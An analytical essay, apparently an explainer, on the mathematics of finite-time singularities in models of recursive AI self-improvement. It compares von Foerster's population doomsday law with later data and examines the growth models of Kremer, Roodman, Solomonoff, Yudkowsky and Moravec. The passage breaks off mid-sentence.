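# Does a finite-time intelligence explosion need infinitely many improvement steps?

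## What a finite-time model says

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. The usual explanation of how one could happen is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The term "intelligence explosion" does not imply anything infinite, but in some mathematical models of the loop, capability exceeds every finite level before a fixed date, t*. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

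Whether a finite-time model needs infinitely many improvement steps depends on what counts as a step and on how much the model claims about the date of the explosion.

The usual starting point is an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than any human could. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord reads the argument as a chain that can continue, with each AI system creating a successor that is better at AI research.

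Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but his argument doesn't establish how much better or how quickly. If each machine improves on its designer by half as much as that designer improved on its own, capability levels off, however many machines follow. If the improvements stay the same size and each design takes less time than the last, capability grows at an increasing rate. To work out the growth curve, a modeller has to specify how current capability affects the rate of progress.

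### The growth equation

Let A stand for capability, meaning whatever quantity a model says is growing: computing speed, efficiency, research labour or intelligence. A common way to write the feedback is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k is positive and sets the overall pace. The exponent p fixes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. With p = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress; with p = 2, doubling capability quadruples it. (Ord writes this exponent as r, and Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes it as φ.)

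The equation has three regimes. When p is below 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential. For example, it grows linearly when p = 0 and quadratically when p = 1/2. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and capability follows a hyperbola that climbs towards a vertical line at t*.

The case p = 2 is the easiest to work through. Set k = 1 and start with A = 1 at time zero. The solution is

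A = 1/(1 − t)

Capability reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, add up to 1, which is t*. Any finite number of doublings finishes before t = 1, and the time remaining equals the length of the last doubling.

A million-fold rise needs only 20 of these doublings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If the unit of time is a year, the twentieth doubling finishes about 30 seconds before t*.

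For other exponents p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, because the quantity must gain twice as much but grows 2^p times as fast. With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the results are as follows.

| Exponent p | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time to complete 20 doublings | t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,048,575 | none |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 2,046 | none |
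| 1 | 1 | 13.9 | none |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 12.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.999999 | 1 |

The models in the rows for p = 1 and p = 1.01 reach a million-fold rise at nearly the same time, although only the second has a singularity. With p = 1.01, most of the time before t* comes after that rise. A forecast of when a model will reach a particular high level may therefore depend very little on whether the model has a singularity.

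The law need not hold exactly for a singularity to follow. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply the equation to recursive self-improvement as an inequality. If capability always rises at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it passes every finite level no later than

A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

where A₀ is the starting level. When the law holds exactly, this expression gives t* itself. Jafari and colleagues also prove the converse case: if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, although it may still grow very fast.

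### The general test

A power of A is a convenient choice, and real progress has no obligation to follow one. The more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any reasonably well-behaved function. Ord derives the date by adding up small gains. When capability stands at A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ past every finite level is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

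If this integral is finite, and f stays positive as capability increases, the model has a singularity. If the integral is infinite, capability may still grow without limit, but doing so takes infinite time. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (León, Peralta and Villa-Morales, 2014) traces this test to W. F. Osgood in 1898.

f must stay positive, a requirement Ord calls the positivity condition. If f falls to zero at even one level, capability stalls there, however steeply f would have risen at higher levels.

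Doublings can get ever shorter without producing a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The times keep shrinking towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The first million doublings take only about 13.8 units of time, yet the total time has no upper limit as the doublings continue. This growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it has no t*.

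A small change to the function reverses the result. With dA/dt = A(log A)^2 and the same starting level, the integral is finite and t* is about 1.44 time units. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives a sufficient condition for a singularity, which is that f eventually grows at least as fast as some fixed power of A greater than 1. A(log A)^2 passes the integral test but fails this condition, because it eventually grows more slowly than every such power. So finding that progress rises slightly faster than in proportion to capability doesn't settle whether there is a singularity, because that depends on f at capability levels nobody has observed.

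Hyperbolic growth, which a power law with p above 1 produces, is one kind of finite-time growth. Solutions of dA/dt = e^A also reach infinity at a finite date, but their curves are not hyperbolas. If A = 0 at t = 0, the solution is A = −log(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t* = 1.

That curve is the logarithm of the hyperbola from the worked example. One millionth of a unit before t*, the hyperbola is at one million and its logarithm is just under 14. The two curves could describe the same machines on different scales. Ord points out that a quantity grows without bound exactly when its logarithm does, so this change of scale cannot create or remove a singularity. It can change almost everything else about the curve's shape, including whether growth is super-exponential.

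### Doublings and generations

An "improvement step" can be defined by measurement, as a doubling of the quantity, or by cause, as a generation. A generation is one complete trip around the self-improvement loop, in which a system helps to build its successor. Chalmers uses the causal sense in *The Singularity* when he restates Good's idea as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn.

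Any quantity that grows without limit doubles infinitely many times, because it must eventually pass every power of 2. This is true of both a straight line and a hyperbola, and the only difference is that the hyperbola completes all its doublings before a fixed date. The number of doublings therefore doesn't show how many causal steps produced the growth. For example, a single generation that makes systems 1,024 times as capable contributes ten doublings, while ten generations that each add about 7 per cent contribute one doubling in total.

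The number of doublings also depends on the scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, is the logarithm of a more basic measure used to calculate the odds of winning. A program that climbs from 1,500 to 3,000 points has doubled once in Elo. On the underlying scale, where 400 points correspond to a factor of ten, it has doubled more than twelve times. The number of versions its developers built along the way is the same on either scale.

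The continuous equation dA/dt = f(A) has no generations. Progress at each instant depends on capability at that same instant, as though every improvement fed back into research with no delay. Ord notes that a continuous process still has a doubling time, but generation time (how long one trip around the loop takes) has no meaning for it. To count generations, a model has to specify how long each trip takes, as Ord's stepwise model does. The halves, quarters and eighths in the p = 2 example are doubling times on a smooth curve. They would be generation times only if each trip around the loop doubled capability, which the equation does not imply.

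### What a model claims about the date

People who quote a singularity date may be making any of three claims:

- Capability will reach a given high level by a certain date.
- Capability will exceed every finite level before a certain date.
- That date will arrive with the growth law still holding.

In the p = 2 example, capability reaches a level L at t = 1 − 1/L. A forecast of a million-fold rise by t = 1 therefore requires the law to hold only until t = 0.999999. The forecast would still be right if capability stopped growing immediately afterwards.

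The claim about every finite level requires much more of the law. There can be no ceiling on capability, however high, and the law must hold at every moment before t*. Even so, capability is finite at each of those moments. It passes each finite level at some time before t*, but there is no time before t* by which it has passed them all.

The formula 1/(1 − t) has no value at t = 1, where it requires division by zero. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, gives the standard definition, in which the solution covers the times from zero up to but not including the singular date T. "Blow-up" means that the quantity tends to infinity as time approaches T from below. Saying that capability will be infinite at the singular date adds a claim about the world that the equation does not imply.

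In the philosophy of mathematics, a potential infinity is a process that can always continue, though only a finite part of it is ever complete. An actual infinity is a complete infinite totality. At every moment before t*, only finitely many doublings are complete, which fits a potential infinity. Whether passing t* would complete an actual infinity is a philosophical question that the growth equation does not determine.

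Few people who work with these models appear to believe that capability will become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings that writers have given to "technological singularity", and comments that few, if any, find it plausible. He names one possible exception, Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, which predicts an infinite information state at the end of a collapsing universe. Ord is not sure whether anyone in the field thinks capability will actually go to infinity, and says that modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*.

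Some economists have treated the infinity as a reason to reject such models. Sandberg describes a paper that requires that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and that it not have started from zero at a finite date in the past. With dA/dt = kA^p, an exponent above 1 breaks the first requirement and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth (p = 1) meets both. Sandberg objects that this assumes the model must hold for all time, which is too much to expect of a highly simplified description of a complicated process. His objection seems right, because the same standard would also count against the exponential if limited resources eventually halt growth, and economists still use exponentials. A hyperbola can fit a long stretch of growth and fail before t*. The fit would then still support forecasts of levels within that stretch, but not the claim that capability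 will pass every finite level.

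## The population law that gave 13 November 2026 as its date

The best-known finite-time growth law describes human population, and its date has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Their article, published in *Science*, gave a date 66 years ahead, so we can now compare a finite-time law with what happened over those 66 years, all the way to t*.

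### The formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply, compete for food and level off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate. A large population can form what the article calls coalitions, which protect people from environmental hazards and improve living conditions, so the growth rate may rise with numbers. For a population N, they wrote this as

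dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated. This is the growth equation with an exponent p of 1 + 1/k, and its solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is another constant.

They then collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to repeat another source. A least-squares fit gave t* = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990:

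N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical gap between formula and data was about 7 per cent. With k so close to 1, p is 2.01, which makes the law almost identical to the p = 2 example worked through earlier. Each doubling uses up about half the time left before t*. (The article prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own general formula gives 0.503.)

### How seriously the authors meant it

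The date is less precise than it looks. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out.

The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and could not fully determine what he intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and kept a straight face throughout. When *Science* sent him a reader's letter about the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke. Other letters were sincerely hostile. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion in reply.

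The article advised cutting the birth rate by about half, using a control mechanism that it named a "peoplo-stat". That advice makes sense only if people can change the growth law before t*. The article does state that N "goes to infinity" on the date, but its warning that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" needs only a large finite population. With the article's figure for the Earth's land area, the formula gives one person per square metre about eleven hours before t*. Reaching that density from the 1960 population takes fewer than sixteen doublings.

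They also limited how far back the law applies. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe. They explained that the law assumes people can communicate, which loses its meaning in the distant past.

### What happened after 1960

At the start of 1960 the formula gives 2.79 billion people, a little below the real figure of about 3 billion. Its later doublings are listed below.

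| Doublings after 1960 | Population on the formula | Date on the formula | Real population at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 billion | September 1993 | about 5.6 billion |
| 2 | 11.2 billion | May 2010 | about 7.0 billion |
| 3 | 22.3 billion | September 2018 | about 7.7 billion |
| 4 | 44.7 billion | October 2022 | about 8.0 billion |
| 5 | 89.3 billion | November 2024 | about 8.2 billion |

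The first doubling came on time. Cohen (1992), in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, put the population at 5.5 billion in late 1992, when the formula gives 5.45 billion. Moffett (1994), in *Population Question Revisited*, put it at about 5.6 billion in the summer of 1994, when the formula gives 5.7 billion. MacEachern dates the real total falling behind the formula to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead of the formula in 1994. The gap then was only a per cent or two, so the date depends on which population estimates one uses.

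The second doubling has not happened. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the current world population as about 8.3 billion, which agrees with the United Nations projection for 2026. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports that the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. If that is right, the population will never reach the level that the formula gave for 2010.

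The world's population reached 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The first doubling took 47 years, about as long as the formula predicts, but the second took 48 years rather than the predicted 23.

The relationship behind the curve, in which more people meant faster growth, broke down in the 1960s, long before the population fell below what the formula predicted. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK. The formula predicted growth of only 1.6 per cent that year, and would not predict 2.3 per cent until late 1983. The population therefore grew faster than predicted for a time, and the lead it built up kept the total near the curve for thirty years, even as the growth rate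 fell. A comparison of the totals in 1990 would still have shown an excellent fit.

In the same article, the demographer Dean Spears explains why. Population grew because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, and death rates can fall only so far. Once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. The acceleration came from a change that could happen only once, and a curve fitted to population totals could not show that.

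### Counting the doublings

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their forecast fairly safe because it extended the evidence by "only 4 percent". That is roughly true in calendar years, since the forecast adds 69 years to 1,958, but it is very wrong in doublings. The fitted curve rises from about 95 million people in the year 0 to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is slightly less than five doublings. It then doubles infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. The real population has doubled about one and a half times since 1960.

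A close fit over five doublings is weak evidence about the tenth, and no evidence about whether doublings continue forever. Data from closer to t* would have the same weakness.

Von Foerster's equation, like other continuous growth equations, has no generations, so it leaves out the roughly two decades a baby needs to grow up and join one of the coalitions. Under the formula, the sixth doubling after 1960 takes about one year and ends in November 2025. Even with no deaths, that would require one birth during the year for every person alive at its start, including men and children.

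Another way to count is by the human effort in each doubling. Carter (2022) observes in *Doomsday Revisited* that each doubling of the world population has involved a roughly constant number of people, of the order of ten billion. The formula explains this if k is exactly 1, which differs from the fitted value by a little more than the stated error. Every doubling then takes about 124 billion person-years, because a population twice as large doubles in half the time. Infinitely many doublings before t* would therefore require infinitely many person-years.

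### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions were more a suggestion than a theory. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism with two links in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The first is that more people have more ideas. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at once, so a larger population has more inventors and everyone can still use each invention. The second link comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until people have only enough to subsist. Better technology feeds more people, and Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* that the extra people soon consume any rise in income.

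The two links together produce a singularity. In the version that Sandberg sets out, technology T grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population L:

(dT/dt)/T = BL

Output is proportional to (TL)^(1−α), where B is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Because α is above zero, doubling the population with unchanged technology less than doubles output, so income per person falls. If income per person has to stay at subsistence, population can grow only as technology improves, and its growth rate is (1 − α)/α times that of technology. Putting the two together gives

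dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] L²

So p is exactly 2, close to the value von Foerster and his students found by fitting a curve. Twice as many people produce ideas at twice the rate, which doubles the population's growth rate.

Kremer tested the prediction that population growth is proportional to population size on estimates from one million BC to 1990. The proportionality holds roughly until about 1950, according to an account of his results published by Equitable Growth, an economic research organisation. Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas separated from one another at the end of the last ice age. If people generate technology, the larger populations should have progressed further during the separation, and he found that they had.

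The second test matters because it does not depend on fitting a curve to time. It supports the link from people to ideas, but it compares only a handful of separate societies, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. It is not evidence that population could become infinite. Kremer claimed only that the relationship held "over most of history", and his argument does not require it to hold up to t*.

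The Malthusian link failed in the twentieth century, when people grew richer and had fewer children, but the link from researchers to ideas may well have survived. Sandberg notes that extremely rapid growth would become likely if mental capital could be copied, as it could be with AI, because adding researchers would no longer depend on extra births.

### Roodman's random explosion

David Roodman extended this line of work from population to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A deterministic law such as von Foerster's gives one path and one date, and every departure from the path is an error that doesn't affect later growth. But a real shock, such as a plague or a run of inventions, changes the size of the economy, and growth continues from the new level.

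Roodman therefore built a stochastic model. Output tends to grow at a rate that depends on its current size, as in the growth equation, but random disturbances push it up or down at every moment. He estimated the model from gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model can produce steady growth or an explosion, depending on the values that fit the data best.

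The effect of randomness is easiest to see by plotting 1/A instead of A. In the p = 2 example, A = 1/(1 − t), so 1/A falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. With random disturbances, 1/A falls irregularly and reaches zero at a different date in each simulation, so the model gives a probability distribution of explosion dates. The median date in Roodman's model was 2047.

His model projects an infinite world economy in 2047. Because the Earth's resources are finite, he took this as a sign that the model must fail at some point. But he didn't think the result should be dismissed, because a model that fits so much of the past and then explodes suggests that steady growth is not the natural state of the system. When he added natural resources that production can damage, growth could also turn into collapse.

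Sandberg quotes a similar view from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population did change regime, but about sixty years before the predicted date, and its growth slowed. If this pattern is general, a fitted t* is a poor guide to when growth will change and in which direction.

### Can the ancient data support the curve?

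All these models rely on estimates for periods when nobody counted the world's people or measured its output. This was the main criticism made by Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the figures for most of history are too unreliable to show a smooth hyperbola and may fit a few jumps between long periods of steadier growth just as well.

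The way scholars assemble these series strengthens the criticism. Hanson (2000) describes how the economic historian Brad DeLong filled gaps in the record of world output. DeLong found a simple relationship between population growth and income per person in data from roughly 1850 to 1950, and used it to infer earlier incomes from earlier population growth. Where he did so, the output figures are partly derived from the population figures and cannot independently confirm them. For population, DeLong followed Kremer in using a single reference work, by McEvedy and Jones, back to 10,000 BC. Other authorities give similar totals, but the account on Equitable Growth's site cautions that agreement between estimates does not make them correct.

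Even taken at face value, Kremer's figures do not follow a hyperbola closely in the ancient period. In the series as listed by Jones (1999) in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, the population doubles from 50 million to 100 million between 1000 BC and 500 BC, growing about 0.14 per cent a year. Between the years 1 and 800 it rises only from 170 million to 220 million, or about 0.03 per cent a year. Growth was less than a quarter as fast, although there were more people and presumably more ideas. The series also has 170 million people in the year 1, where von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million.

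The reply is that errors of this size cannot remove the long-run acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of about 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.06 per cent from then until 1500, 0.2 per cent from 1500 to 1750 and 0.6 per cent from 1750 to 1950. If the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the first average still lies between about 0.03 and 0.05 per cent, because the growth is spread over thousands of years.

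That reply seems right about the acceleration, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve. Hanson fitted the history of world output with three exponential modes, hunting, farming and industry, each growing far faster than the one before. An exponential has no t*, and neither does any finite sequence of them. On this reading, the natural improvement step is a new mode of growth, and the record contains two such steps. A singularity would require infinitely many modes, at intervals that add up to a finite time.

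## Computers that speed up their own designers: Solomonoff, Yudkowsky, Moravec and Kurzweil

If computers could do the research in Kremer's loop, each improvement in computing would add to the workforce that makes the next one. Several computer scientists and futurists turned this idea into growth models between 1985 and 2003. They all started from Moore's law, which they used loosely to mean that computing gets exponentially cheaper or faster.

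### Solomonoff's two equations

Ray Solomonoff was an AI researcher who worked mainly on inductive inference, or how a machine can draw general conclusions from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones. The last three are a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability, one with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and one with many times that capacity. He used a growth model to estimate how long the final stage would take.

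The model follows two quantities. The size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both equal 1 at the start, and they change as follows:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. In this model, A is a constant, not capability. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when humans do all the research, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

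The second equation is another way of writing dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, and since both quantities start at 1, it follows that

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

Substituting this into the first equation leaves an equation for the community alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square comes from feedback, because a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate, and each dollar then buys more researchers. When c is large, the other terms hardly matter, and the model becomes the growth equation with p = 2.

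Solomonoff noted that c approaches infinity at a finite time for any positive R. With no spending, c stays at 1. His published dates are slightly later than those the integral test gives.

| Spending rate R | Infinity point in Solomonoff's paper (years) | Infinity point from the integral (years) | Community reaches 100 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
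| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 | 21.3 |

Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity point by only 17 years. Each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the old rate. Once the community is large, the infinity point is about 11.5/c years away, almost regardless of the budget.

### A hundredfold community

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. He allowed ten thousand such machines for the whole computer science community, which would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved ten times over forty years, they would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025. He started the model there and assumed spending of ten million dollars a year, so R = 0.1 and the infinity point falls around 2036.

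He did not forecast an infinite community. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought a growth factor of at least 100 very likely within the 11 years. In the model, the community reaches that factor after fewer than seven doublings, about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

| Size of community | Years after the start | Time left before infinity | Computing power per dollar |
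|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 2.9 years | 14 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 1.4 years | 56 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 8.7 months | 222 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 4.3 months | 887 |
| 64 | 10.8 | 2.2 months | 3,549 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6 weeks | 8,664 |

To show what a community of that size could mean for everyone else, Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year instead of over the previous hundred.

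The last column shows what this forecast assumes about hardware. Computing power per dollar has to rise about 8,700-fold, or 13 doublings, which would take 52 years at the old rate. Including the thousandfold improvement between 1985 and the start of the model, the total is nearly seven orders of magnitude. Solomonoff recognised that the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling. They had done so until then only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He thought that technologies already on the horizon could supply "several more orders of magnitude", and admitted that beyond those he had only a faith based on past performance. Even his finite, hundredfold forecast may rest partly on that faith.

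In an afterthought he corrected two of his estimates. The hardware for one human-level machine might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had assumed, but he had probably overestimated the machine needed to match the whole community by at least the same factor. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which carry little information, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive.

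The model has no generations. New machines start contributing at the moment of purchase, and their discoveries lower prices immediately.

### Yudkowsky's halving series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, gave a version that needs no calculus. In a November 1996 message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Yudkowsky (1996) started from the claim that computer power doubles every two years. If computers do the research, he argued, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Computer power then "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". Later that month he announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which spells out the steps.

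Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes the passage. A group of human-equivalent computers spends two years doubling computer speeds. The group then does another two subjective years of work, but at double speed this takes one calendar year. The third doubling takes six months, and "six months later, the computing power goes to infinity". Those last six months contain all the remaining doublings, of three months, six weeks and so on. The total is

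2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Ord credits Solomonoff with a series of this kind, in which the first doubling takes two years and the singularity comes after four. Solomonoff's paper instead gives the two equations, with a halving time that starts at four years. Its closest match to the series is a remark that the halving time would fall to two years once the artificial community is as large as the human one. Solomonoff's community also grows by buying more researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's researchers think faster but stay the same in number.

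In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling of speed is also a new generation of computers. The researchers work at one speed until they finish a design, then move to the faster computers and begin again. The series therefore needs infinitely many generations within four years, and infinite subjective work, because each generation takes two subjective years. A million-fold speed-up needs only 20 generations and forty subjective years. It comes two minutes before the four years are up, and the next generation would have to design, build and switch on its successor in one minute. Long before then, the time needed to make hardware would probably limit how quickly one generation could follow another.

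If researchers could instead use each small improvement as soon as they made it, the same assumptions would give a smooth curve with p = 2. The singularity would come after 2.9 years instead of four, and doublings would no longer correspond to generations.

In Yudkowsky-style forecasts, most of the time passes before the series starts. *Nanotechnology*, another message with the same argument, uses eighteen-month doublings, so it reaches infinity three years after computers match human researchers. It puts the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12, and dates the Singularity to about 2025. Closing that gap takes 17 ordinary doublings, or about 25 years. A later edition of the essay, copied in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), gives 2021. Both dates have passed, but this doesn't test the halving series, because the dates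 depend mainly on when computers would match human researchers.

### Whether Yudkowsky believed the infinity

In his first message, Yudkowsky stated the infinity without qualification. When Hanson challenged the argument two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He added that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. In 2001 a reader calculated that, if the halving had already begun, the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) answered that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection" and would begin only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed.

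He defended the series as a "least-case argument". It counted only gains in speed, leaving out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence, so he expected real progress to be faster. Hanson (1998) replied the same day that the scenario might be "greatly optimistic" in other ways and so could not yet serve as a lower bound. Hanson's logic was right, because leaving out sources of progress makes a forecast cautious only if its other assumptions are cautious too, and the series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

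### Does doubling the researchers double the pace?

Hanson had questioned that assumption from the start. In answer to the first message, Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power is not the same as being smart, and that the step from calendar years to subjective years needed an argument. In 1998 he added that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over the previous half-century, but progress had not sped up in proportion. He also would not expect progress to become twice as fast if the number of researchers doubled the following year.

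That history has two possible explanations, with different consequences for Solomonoff's model. One is that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose the pace of progress rises only with the square root of the community's size, so doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41 per cent. The term Ac then becomes A√c, and p falls from 2 to 1.5. With R = 0.1, the community reaches a hundred times its original size after 16.2 years instead of 10.9, and the singularity comes after 17.9 years instead of 11.0. The model still has a singularity even if additional researchers help much less than this, because any positive power of c in that term keeps p above 1.

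The other explanation is that each halving of cost takes more work than the one before. The singularity disappears if the work required at least doubles each time, but if it grows by a smaller factor, the singularity remains and comes later. Hanson's observation fits either explanation, so it casts doubt on the forecast dates but doesn't settle whether the model has a singularity.

The history is also less direct evidence against Yudkowsky's version, which speeds up each researcher instead of adding more researchers. A researcher working at double speed does not duplicate anyone's work. But faster thinking does not overcome the second problem, and it does not speed up factories or physical experiments.

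In the same discussion, William Kitchen (1996) raised a different objection, that computers were already helping to design computers through circuit simulators, automatic layout tools, compilers and spreadsheets. The number of designers had also grown. Kitchen concluded that the two-year doubling already included a good deal of feedback and should not be treated as the output of unassisted humans working at a fixed speed. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, with a doubling time that might be shorter but would still be constant.

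Yudkowsky later discussed such tools in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined that engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to suppose that their progress would fall to its 1998 level, though he admitted that he could not give the real answer because he did not work at Intel. If he was right, better computers were only one source of the engineers' progress. Kitchen's feedback would then be real but weak, and Yudkowsky's argument would depend on what happens when computers replace the engineers.

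### Moravec's equations for knowledge and speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the change from helping to replacing explicit. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. (Vernor Vinge was the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity.) Each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed:

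V = exp(W)

If a fixed number of humans add knowledge at a steady rate, W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

dW/dt = V

The solution is V = −1/t, where time t runs from negative values up to zero. This is the p = 2 hyperbola again, with its singularity at t = 0. Knowledge is the logarithm of V, so W = log(−1/t).

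Each step in this model is an innovation, by which Moravec meant an independent advance whose effect multiplies those of the others. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Reaching the singularity takes infinitely many innovations, and their effects must all continue to multiply.

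He thought it more realistic to assume that humans keep working while computers gradually overtake them. This changes the second equation to dW/dt = 1 + V, which still produces a singularity. If human research alone doubles computer speed every two years, then thirteen years before the singularity computers do about one hundredth as much research as people, and progress is only 1 per cent faster than Moore's law. Seven years before the singularity, progress is 10 per cent faster. Two years before it, computers do as much research as people.

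So a long record of steady doublings is weak evidence against a later acceleration of this kind, since the model produces almost exactly such a record until computers do a noticeable share of the research. This partly answers Kitchen, but only if computers add their own research to that of humans. Kitchen's design tools instead make humans more productive. If faster tools had been multiplying human output for decades, progress should already have accelerated, unless the problems were also getting harder.

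Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing store of knowledge takes more computation. He then tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The singularity remains with V = exp(√W), but growth is only exponential with V = W. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, then V = W². With humans still contributing, this gives W = tan(t), which has a singularity at t = π/2. Moravec was surprised that the singularity first appears between V = W and V = W², a region he had expected to be tame.

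He returned to that region four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and solved

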